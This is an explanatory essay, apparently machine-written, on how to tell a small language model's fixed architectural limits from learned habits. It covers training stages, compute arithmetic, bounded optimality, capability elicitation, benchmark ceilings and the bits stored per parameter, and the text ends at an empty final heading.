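# Parametric and behavioral limits on what a budget-constrained model can do

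## How a language model uses its weights, its context and its tokens

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers often build one to a budget by keeping it small enough for a laptop or a phone, or by training it to answer briefly so that each answer costs less. When such a model fails at a task, the cause may be its build or a habit from training, and the user sees the same wrong answer in both cases. A limit that comes from the build is called parametric. For example, the model may have too few parameters to store a fact, or it may be unable to take in the whole document at once. A limit that comes from a training habit is called behavioral, such as when the model ends its reasoning after one page but needed three to reach the answer.

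The difference matters more now because developers do much of their work after a model's size is fixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to later rounds of training and extra computation at the time of use, and a smaller share to size alone. A small model's first test score may therefore understate what it can do after further work, or it may already be close to the highest score a model of that size can reach.

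### From text to the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, share a vocabulary of 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). English text has more tokens than words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that a web collection of 16.2 billion words converted to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The ratio depends on the vocabulary and the language.

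A language model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one unit in the network affects another. The parameters are grouped into layers, which nearly all current language models arrange in a design called the transformer.

To produce a token, the software runs a forward pass. It first replaces each input token with a row of numbers, then passes the rows through the layers in order. Inside each layer, a step called attention lets each position use information from relevant earlier positions, so the row for "it" can pick up information from the noun it refers to. A second step, the feed-forward block, transforms each row separately. After the last layer, the software turns the final row into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary and draws one token.

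The model then adds the new token to its input and begins the next pass. Its weights don't change while it writes, so any difference between one pass and a later one comes from the tokens added in between. A model in use therefore has two stores of information, the weights fixed by training and the growing text in its input.

### Context, written reasoning and stopping

The prompt and the growing output must together fit into the context window, the most tokens the model can take into account at once. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists a native window of 32,768 tokens for its Qwen3-4B model, and 131,072 with YaRN, a method that rescales how the model encodes positions. The default settings reserve 32,768 tokens for output and 8,192 for a typical prompt.

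Every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to an equation. A model can still spend more computation on a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes input to later passes. This is called written reasoning, or chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until it meets a grinder and stays dry until it drowns. One system answered "sugar cube" at once and then justified it line by line. Another reasoned in writing, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on coffee. A single riddle doesn't measure how much written reasoning helps, but it shows the mechanism, since the wrong candidates were on the page, where later passes could take account of them.

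The model also has to end its own output. It does this by producing a stop token from its vocabulary, after which the software stops calling the model. The Qwen team ended the replies in its fine-tuning examples with such a token, so the model learned to predict it like any other. Qwen3 models use another token to close the reasoning and open the answer. How long a model reasons therefore depends on the probability it gives these tokens at each position, which depends on its weights and the text so far.

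If the model never produces a stop token, the context window eventually fills. *Stop reasons and fallback*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, lists one code for a reply that the model completed and another for a reply that filled the window, which developers should treat as incomplete.

### What each stage of training adds

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the quantity that pretraining maximizes:

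J(θ) = E[ Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for all the parameters, xₜ for the token at position t, and E for the average over the training texts. Training adjusts the parameters so that they give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Facts, grammar and styles of argument all enter the weights this way because they help predict that token.

The Qwen team trained all its Qwen3 models, including the small ones, on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. It then trained them on about 5 trillion tokens weighted towards science, code and reasoning, and then on hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of 32,768. That last step lengthened the usable context window, which therefore depends on training as well as architecture. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the middle of this process as a separate stage, called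 mid-training, which commonly extends the context to between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning brings it closer to answering them. Developers collect prompts with example replies and train the model on the replies, using the same next-token method as in pretraining. This teaches the model the form of an answer, including where the reasoning goes and where the reply ends.

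Most current training recipes end with reinforcement learning. For mathematics and code, developers can use checkable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program tests each result, and training shifts the weights towards the attempts that passed. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that when every prompt has an automatic test of correctness, developers don't need a second model to judge the replies, and so avoid that judge's errors. This stage can be short. The Qwen team used 3,995 problems, and its largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 percent over 170 training steps.

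So few problems cannot have taught the model much new mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, offers the likelier explanation that reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot strengthen an attempt it never makes. Reinforcement learning does add judgment about when to stop, among other things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites a consistent result, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved a Qwen model but failed on a Llama model from Meta. The guide attributes the difference to whether the model already showed self-correction before this stage began, rather than to size or architecture. The result also suggests that there is no strict division in which pretraining supplies knowledge and later stages supply behavior, since here a habit of reasoning had to be in place early.

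Developers can change what a model accomplishes without changing its weights by using a wrapper, or scaffold, which is software that calls the model, feeds it text or tools and uses its output. A wrapper might run a search and paste the results into the prompt, pass a sum to a calculator, or request ten answers and keep the most common one. Bengio and colleagues call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components. A wrapper can change the input and the number of calls, while fine-tuning can change the values of the weights but ordinarily not the number of weights or layers.

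### Where a budget can sit

Budget limits last longest when they are built into a model's design, as when a developer chooses fewer parameters, fewer layers or a shorter context window. Adding parameters or layers later usually means a new pretraining run, whereas lengthening the window may need only a brief extension. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained a family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of fully public data, then used 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the model's size, to extend the window to about 65,000 tokens. YaRN extends a window with a change of settings, although Qwen warns that it may worsen results on shorter texts.

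A budget can also come from what the model has learned about how long to reason before it answers and when to produce the stop token. Olmo 3 shows that a model's architecture doesn't determine these habits. Ettinger and colleagues made two versions of one base model, with the same number of parameters and layers. The Think version writes a long passage of reasoning before each answer, while the Instruct version answers directly. Qwen3 can do both with a single set of weights, and users choose between them with a flag in their message.

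Prompting changes some of these learned habits more easily than others. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys ways to shorten reasoning, some of which retrain the model while others only change the prompt or how the software picks tokens. It cites studies in which models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning often kept reasoning after being told to go straight to the answer, while models that had learned through supervised fine-tuning followed the instruction.

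Finally, the software that serves a model can impose a budget by counting tokens and cutting off the output at a fixed number. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a milder form, in which the software stops the reasoning at a threshold the user chooses and inserts an instruction to answer based on the reasoning so far.

### An example model and its costs

The calculations here use an invented model with 4 billion parameters, 36 layers and a context window of 128,000 tokens, whose developers trained it to reason within 4,000 tokens. Its shape is close to that of Qwen3-4B, which also has 36 layers, but it is trained to reason much more briefly. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 output tokens for most queries, eight times as many, and 38,912 for competition problems. The example model's 4,000 tokens, or somewhat under 3,000 English words, fill about 3 percent of its window, so it will stop reasoning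 out of trained habit long before it reaches the window's limit.

Kaplan and colleagues supply the rule for its running cost. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. With N parameters, that makes about 2N operations per token, plus a separate amount for attention. The rule has outlasted the models of 2020: *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still counts two operations per parameter. Leaving attention out, the example model costs:

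- per token: 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations
- per 4,000-token answer: 4,000 × 8 billion = 3.2 × 10^13 operations

Reading the prompt costs the same per token, so a 1,000-token question adds a quarter to the bill.

Attention adds little enough computation to ignore at this length, but not at much longer ones. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token, where width is the number of values in each row that passes through the layers. If the example model has a width of 2,560, the figure Qwen lists for the newer Qwen3.5-4B, attention adds about 0.7 billion operations per token at 4,000 tokens of context, or 9 percent. It equals the parameter computation at about 43,000 tokens and is roughly three times as large when the window is full.

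The same arithmetic gives the computation needed to change a model's design. Training takes about 6N operations per token because calculating the corrections to the weights takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly the number it would use to generate 22 billion answers of 4,000 tokens each.

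In the example model, every parameter works on every token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. The largest Qwen3 model stores 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion per token. Alibaba's newest small release, Qwen4-35B-A3B, stores 35 billion and uses about 3 billion per token, as its name indicates (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). By the rule above, it needs about 6 billion operations per token, fewer than the example model, though it stores almost nine times as many parameters. Capacity for knowledge and computation per token are therefore separate limits, and a developer can raise one while lowering the other.

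Results from the Olmo family suggest why people expect ceilings and habits to respond differently to later work. Ettinger and colleagues compare two models with 32 billion parameters, the older OLMo 2 Instruct and the newer Olmo 3.1 Think, which reasons at length. The newer model scored 80.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, up from 4.6, but its score on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 37.2 to 30.9. Reasoning improved greatly without added parameters, while factual recall did not improve. The comparison is loose because the newer model also had different pretraining data, and it gained nine points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge.

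A common claim is that wrappers cannot easily overcome a model's parametric limits, while fine-tuning or a wrapper can undo its behavioral limits. These scores cannot establish this claim, and it needs testing.

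## How to tell a fixed ceiling from a learned habit

Testing the claim requires a definition of the best a model could do that doesn't depend on how well anyone has trained it so far. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) offers a suitable one by defining the best program relative to the machine that runs it.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian objected to an older ideal, perfect rationality, under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected value. No real machine can meet that standard, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on the clock.

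They therefore split an agent into an architecture M, which is a fixed interpreter, and a program l, which M runs one time step at a time. L_M is the set of all programs that M can run. Each program produces a pattern of behavior, meaning a rule that leads from everything the agent has perceived so far to what it does next. The feasible set contains the patterns that at least one program can produce on time:

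Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

Let V(l, M, E) be the average value the agent achieves when M runs l across a set of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is the one that maximizes it:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

A chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can store about 67 million bits, so it could hold any of roughly 2^67,000,000 different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of those programs has the best expected result under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

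The definition applies to a language model if we treat the architecture as the machine and the weights as the program. The number of parameters, the number of layers, the context window and the arithmetic of the forward pass stay fixed, and L_M is the set of all possible weight settings. The example model has 4 billion weights at 16 bits each, which allows 2^64,000,000,000 settings. A parametric limit is a shortfall that would remain even with the best of these settings.

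A better program can noticeably improve performance on an unchanged machine. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that reads addresses with neural networks of different speeds while letters arrive at unpredictable intervals. At about six letters a minute, a well-chosen sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

The mapping is inexact in several places. In the mail sorter, the networks were part of the program, and the machine only limited how large they could be. Counting a network's size as part of the machine is a choice that suits a developer who fixes the size before training better than someone who rents a server and could load a larger model tomorrow.

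Nobody chooses a language model's weights directly, either. Russell and Subramanian did consider learned programs, and proved that under certain conditions

V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with high probability. Here ε limits how far each learned rule falls below the best rule of the same running time, and ε_q limits the error in estimating how good each rule is. The proof needs a type of rule that a learning algorithm can reliably fit from a reasonable number of examples. No comparable guarantee covers the pretraining of a large transformer, so the best weights may be far better than any that training finds.

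The best weights also depend on the tasks in E. A model with every parameter devoted to chess would probably beat a general-purpose model of the same architecture at chess and be useless for anything else. Finally, a prompt is formally an input, but a prompt with instructions for how to proceed also partly functions as a program.

### Four levels of performance

The gap between the present weights and the best possible ones combines very different shortfalls. One sentence in the prompt might fix a bad habit, while adding missing knowledge might take months of pretraining. Four levels of performance help distinguish these shortfalls. The scores below are invented for the 4-billion-parameter example model on a set of mathematics problems.

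| Level | What may vary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed score | Nothing | 40% |
| Same-weights best | Prompt, sampling settings, length of reasoning, number of runs | 50% |
| Small-change best | All of that, plus a small change to the weights | 65% |
| Architecture's best | All of that, with any weights at all | Unknown, at least 65% |

Each level in the table allows everything the level above it allows, so the score can only stay the same or rise as you move down. The 10-point gap between the deployed score and the best score with the same weights comes from a habit that a user can correct without changing the weights.

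The next 15 points need only a little training. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how such a gap can arise. A small transformer learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, had already formed a general method for the task in its weights. But answers it had memorized earlier interfered with that method and lowered its scores on new sums until further training removed those answers.

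The gap between the small-change best and the architecture's best comes from facts and skills that the weights have room for but that the model never learned. Strictly, this is a gap in training, and only the gap between the architecture's best and a perfect score is a ceiling of the design. But missing knowledge also acts as a ceiling for a developer who cannot afford another pretraining run, so it makes sense to count stored knowledge among the parametric limits.

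A small change to the weights can also add new information. If the fine-tuning examples contain the test answers, the score will rise without unlocking any unused ability. The definition of "small" should therefore include both how much the examples teach and how far the weights move.

Experiments can only show that an architecture can reach at least a certain score, by finding weights that reach it. The two versions of Olmo 3 share an architecture, so the version that answers directly could, with different weights, score at least as high as the version that reasons at length. Proving that no weights could do better takes an argument about storage or the number of computing steps.

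### Wrappers that enlarge the machine

The best result a model can reach with the same weights depends on what its wrapper is allowed to do. A re-running wrapper only runs the model more. It might request ten answers and keep the most common, or block the stop token so the reasoning continues. All the knowledge and nearly all the computation still come from the model's weights. An augmenting wrapper adds outside information or computation, such as a search index, a calculator or a program that checks whether code runs.

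Adding a wrapper that augments a model, such as a calculator, makes a larger machine. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the combination has a different machine M and a larger feasible set, so its score doesn't measure the ceiling of the model alone. They write kM for a machine with k times the speed or memory of M, and use it to identify programs that only need better hardware. For some fixed k, such a program running on kM does at least as well as any program on M, once the environment is complex enough.

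They also point out that a faster machine differs from a longer time limit, because the programs they study set their own running time. Similarly, raising a language model's token limit adds no computation if the model has learned to stop early, say at 4,000 tokens.

The distinction between the two types of wrapper isn't sharp. A wrapper that runs the model ten times leaves the parameters, context window and per-token compute unchanged, but it uses ten times the compute of a single run. A developer who budgets per answer rather than per token would therefore say that even this wrapper exceeds the machine's limits. How the wrapper picks among the ten answers also matters. Keeping the most common answer adds almost no information, while keeping the one that passes a hidden test adds information the model didn't have.

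Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They treat prompts and sampling settings as conditions under which someone tests that function, but they count a wrapper that chains many calls together in complex ways as a new model. By that rule, a wrapper that re-runs the model in an elaborate way would count as a new model even though it adds no knowledge. To find where a limit comes from, it is more useful to ask what the wrapper adds than how complex it is.

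Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute that shows why this matters. Webb and colleagues found that language models match or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell found that scores fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly without a Python interpreter.

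An interpreter augments the model, so success with one doesn't show that the model alone can solve the shuffled puzzles. It can still support the narrower claim that the model handles analogies but fails at counting. If prompting the model to reason step by step were enough to fix the counting, the same weights could solve the whole task without an interpreter.

### Why a nonzero probability is not an ability

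The same-weights best overstates what a model can do if attempts are unlimited, because a language model gives some probability to nearly every sequence of tokens and would eventually produce any answer. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. Nobody would say that UNIFORM can prove theorems, yet with a vocabulary as large as Qwen3's, it would produce a given 100-token proof about once in 10^518 attempts.

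Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training, rather than every behavior that is merely possible. They call later training elicitation if it makes those behaviors more reliable, and creation if it brings new behaviors within reach.

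Their formula comes from a common form of reinforcement learning, which raises the reward of the replies while penalizing movement away from the original model:

maximize E[ R(x, y) ] − β KL( q ‖ p₀ )

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply, and R is the reward. The original model's probabilities are p₀, and the trained model's are q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best q is

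q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and a reply that started at zero stays there.

Suppose a model reasons soundly on a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and sound reasoning earns a reward of 1 while faulty reasoning earns 0. At β = 0.2 the factor is e^5, or about 148, and sound reasoning rises to 13 percent of replies. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the share rises to 96 percent. A benchmark score can therefore rise sharply even though the model has gained no reasoning that it couldn't produce before.

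The formula gives the end point of ideal training, but real training can reward a good reply only after sampling one. If a good reply turns up once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. If it turns up once in a billion attempts, the chance is about one in a million.

Supervised fine-tuning fits the same scheme. Replies that are more common in the demonstrations than in the model's own output act as if they had a high reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the demonstrations contain something the model never produces, that implied reward becomes infinite. Li and Liu treat this breakdown as the boundary between elicitation and creation. They distinguish four regimes:

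- Demonstration-covered elicitation: the model already produces the behavior under ordinary sampling, and training stabilizes it. Answer formats and tone are typical cases.
- Tail reweighting: the behavior is rare in a single attempt but turns up among many. Training can make it common, which is easy to mistake for creation.
- Barrier-crossing discovery: success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, as in long proofs or tasks with many tool calls. Getting there takes search, rewards for partial progress, or tools.
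- Unsupported: the model has no practical chance of producing the behavior, so there is nothing to reward. It needs new data, a different architecture or more pretraining.

Search can succeed where plain sampling almost always fails, because it can retry single steps. If a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. A wrapper that can check each step and retry the failures needs about 40 single-step attempts on average. The checker adds information, so this is an augmenting wrapper.

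Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can create abilities, but they credit the search, feedback or tools that accompany it. They also reject the view that supervised fine-tuning can only produce weak imitation, because the method doesn't determine where its examples come from. If one model learns from rewards and another from ordinary human demonstrations, a difference in their scores may come from the data. It is fairer to train the second model on answers that a checker has selected.

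Their argument is conceptual, and they don't offer a single way to measure accessible support. Its boundary also depends on the sampling budget, since a reply that appears once in a million attempts is out of reach for a user who samples 100 times but within reach for a laboratory that samples 10 million. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the boundary explicit with two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a task, though the choice of thresholds is still a convention. Below a tiny value ε, success is statistically impossible; above a higher value δ, the model solves the task reliably; in between, results vary from one attempt to the next.

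### Competence, performance and trying

Psychologists faced a similar problem earlier. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how someone uses that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who is confused by the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs.

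Language models fail in comparable ways. Evaluators can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and require the reply "1" or "2". They can also compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. In experiments that Millière and Rathkopf describe, comparing probabilities often gave better results. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating the information in those probabilities as the model's competence and its prompted answers as performance.

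Test format matters most for small models. Hu and Frank argue in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) that the extra demands of a test can hide what weaker models can do, as they do with young children. An evaluator who gives a large and a small model the same awkward question may therefore attribute the small model's worse performance entirely to its size, when the format is partly responsible.

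Competence and performance don't correspond exactly to ceilings and habits, however. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and they class a shortage of computation as an obstacle to performance. This is right for a model that stops reasoning too soon, since failure on a small token budget is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

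Millière and Rathkopf extend the point to Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before each token. One test sentence concerns someone who made lamps from glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions Huginn favored "jars" as the missing words, and with more it favored "glow sticks". They interpret this as a competence the model had all along, but the ideal conditions that reveal a competence can include more computation than the budget allows. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it failed because it had too little computation, that would be a parametric limit.

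Harding and Sharadin define capability without referring to ideal conditions. Roughly, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model doesn't need a will to count as trying to add, as long as addition is the best explanation of its output. Evaluators can check this by changing the input. The model's answer to "What is 23 + 34?" should change if 23 becomes 24, and stay the same if the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to output 57 whatever the question fails this check, even though 57 is the correct answer to the original question.

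The definition separates models that try a task and fail from models that do something else. For example, training a model on human preferences makes it much less likely to attempt hate speech, but Harding and Sharadin argue that the capability usually remains. They think a prompt for written reasoning, by contrast, raises the model's chance of success without changing what it is trying to do. On their account, a model that reasons too briefly is therefore trying under poor conditions.

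Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that a behavioral check cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs, and that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant. They also acknowledge a harder case, a model whose training worked so well that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it has lost the ability. Philosophers have raised the same objection about people since the 1960s. One fix is to require that the attempt be practically available to the model, which Harding and Sharadin measure by how likely the model is to make it. Their definition then needs a probability threshold, as accessible support does.

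### Three practical tests

An evaluator can begin by running the same problems with token limits of, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. If accuracy keeps rising, the shorter limits were holding the model back. If accuracy stays flat, the model may have reached its ceiling, or it may have stopped at 3,000 tokens out of habit, so the evaluator needs to record how many tokens it wrote. Forcing the model to continue may still not raise accuracy if it never learned to use long reasoning, which is a real possibility for models trained under a token cap.

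Another test is to draw many samples and count a problem as solved if any of them is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, which suggests tail reweighting as a remedy. The test misleads when guessing is easy. On a question with four options, random guessing finds the right answer within ten attempts 94 percent of the time. The test works best on problems with long or unusual answers, or where someone also checks the reasoning.

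The evaluator can also look for the smallest weight change that lets the model do the task. If teaching the task takes very little computation compared with the model's original training, Harding and Sharadin regard that as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. They suggest using the amount of computation needed to measure how hard the ability is to elicit. The training examples need as much scrutiny as the computation, since even a short run on a stronger model's solutions may teach the model something new.

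All three tests are better at finding habits than at proving ceilings. A success shows the model can do at least that well, while a failure may only mean nobody tried the right prompt or examples. One response is to look at what a great many developers achieved with similar resources.

### Where thousands of models level off

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026. Most of the models are fine-tuned versions of openly available base models, made by many developers. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers plotted each model's score against the computation used to pretrain its base model, and estimated how high the scores reach at each level of computation.

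They took as the ceiling the 0.98 quantile, the line that 98 percent of models at a given level of computation fall on or below. The line has the form

ceiling(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + bz)

where z is the logarithm of pretraining computation and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The fitted values y₀ and L set the floor and height of the curve, and a and b set its position and steepness. To keep the line near the top of the data, the fitting procedure penalizes it about 49 times as heavily for passing below a model as for passing above one by the same distance.

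They avoided using the highest score because a single odd model can set it. One version of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83 percent on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36. When a training method works, other developers usually reproduce the result, so an isolated high score may come from test questions in the training data.

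To test whether the ceilings last, the researchers divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the line on each of the first three, and checked it against models from the next period. A ceiling is stable if about 2 percent of the newer models exceed it.

| Benchmark | Subject | Ceiling at 10^24 operations | Over time | Gain from later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 56% | Stable | Small |
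| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable | Small |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable | Small |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Stable | Small |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat | Large |
| MATH level 5 | Hard mathematics | 54% | Moved most | Large |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the fitted line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In mathematics, newer models scored above the line more often than the intended 2 percent, especially in the earliest comparison.

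The last column is the study's closest test of the common claim. Base models already score close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, so later training has little room to raise their scores, but they start far below it in mathematics and instruction following. We would expect this pattern if knowledge comes mainly from pretraining while later training can still improve how a model reasons and responds. BBH and MuSR fit less well because they test reasoning but show small gains and stable ceilings.

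These ceilings reflect what developers have achieved, and a better recipe could raise them. They fall between the small-change best and the architecture's best, because the fine-tuning runs varied in size and some may have added new information. Leaked test problems could also have inflated the mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing newer models' scores on the 2025 AIME with their scores on an older mathematics test. They found no clear sign of inflation in 90 models, although a modest effect remains possible.

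The horizontal axis also shows training computation rather than parameter count. Pretraining the example model on 30 trillion tokens takes as much computation as pretraining a model ten times its size on a tenth of the text. Both models would appear at the same point on the axis, although the larger one would have much more capacity to store facts. A stable line on these charts therefore doesn't by itself establish a parametric limit.

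A separate analysis in the study does use parameter count. It puts the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters at 94 percent on the mathematics benchmark and 52 percent on MMLU-Pro at the end of the period. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models have nearly caught up in mathematics, while larger ones keep their advantage in knowledge.

The same analysis shows that size alone fixed neither ceiling. At the start of the period, the estimates for 13 billion parameters were 3 percent in mathematics and 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, so the knowledge score more than tripled, to 52 percent, with no change in size. Size still matters in mathematics. At the end of the period, its estimated effect in log-odds was larger there (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47), but a model at 94 percent has few points left to gain. The 52 percent on MMLU-Pro reflects how much knowledge developers had managed to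 put into 13 billion parameters by then, which may be well short of what that many parameters can hold.

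## What a fixed number of parameters can store

To measure directly how much a model has stored, researchers count bits. A multiple-choice score cannot show this, because reasoning and guessing raise it too. The number of bits in a fact is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single it out from the alternatives. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, because halving that range nine times leaves roughly one year.

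A model stores each fact across multiple weights. In the usual account, the feed-forward blocks work as a memory: some units respond to a pattern in the text, such as a country's name followed by "capital", and their outgoing weights raise the probability of the matching answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites experiments that traced individual facts to particular units and then edited them. But other parts of the network can also store facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed every feed-forward block from small models, the models still stored as much per parameter, provided they trained for long enough. It therefore makes sense to measure capacity against all the parameters.

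### Counting bits in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li needed facts that no model could infer or have seen before, so they made up people. A program gave each person a name and a pronoun, and drew a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random. It then wrote a six-sentence English biography, choosing among 50 wordings for each sentence. The researchers trained models from scratch on only these biographies.

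The program could draw 67,200 different birth dates, so a date takes 16 bits to store. It had 263 employers to choose from, so an employer takes 8 bits. Together with the other attributes, each person takes 47.6 bits. The sixth sentence gives the city where the person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines the city.

The probabilities that a model gives to the correct text show how many of these bits it has learned:

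bits per parameter = N · [ log₂( N₀ / e^p₁ ) + log₂( S₀ / e^p₂ ) ] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the 160 million names the program could have drawn, S₀ is the number of possible sets of attributes, and P is the number of parameters. The losses p₁ and p₂ measure how badly the model predicts names and attributes. Each is the average of −ln(probability) for the correct text, counting only the tokens that carry facts and not stock phrases such as "was born on". A model that always recalls the attributes has p₂ = 0 and scores the full 47.6 bits per person. If it assigns the correct set a probability of 1/1,024, it scores 10 bits fewer, and if it guesses at random, it scores zero.

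Across models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, capacity peaked at slightly over 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. Reaching 2 bits required each fact to appear 1,000 times in training, usually in different words. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit. Varied wording also mattered because a model trained on one fixed biography per person can memorize it word for word and still be unable to answer a question about it.

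Junk in the training text also reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without the junk. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage, as a website's name might do in real data, cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold, so labeling the data can make a tenfold difference in useful knowledge between models of the same size.

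### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a storage capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so a string takes 704. After training, they calculated how many bits were needed to encode the strings using the model's predictions, and counted the reduction as memorized. The amount memorized rose with the number of training strings, then leveled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings.

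The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from the tasks. Every token of a random string counts towards the total, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, even though the model also uses weights to learn the sentences around them. A model can reproduce a random string by continuing from the tokens before it. The facts in a biography appear in varying order and wording, so the model has to associate each one with a name.

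Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. They ran a million training steps of 2,048 strings each, enough to go through a set of 36,000 strings about 57,000 times. It is unclear how much this mattered, since Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training past 1,000 exposures would add much.

The number of bits a model can store per parameter varies by task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same kind of measurement to small transformers trained to memorize random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The 2-bit figure is the most relevant of the three for question answering, because it counts facts that the model can recall when asked.

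Morris and colleagues point out that all these numbers are lower bounds on what the architecture could hold, because training may not find the best weights. The only certain upper bound is the size of the weights, usually 16 bits each. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised their estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the extra precision seems to go mostly unused for storage.

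### What the example model could hold

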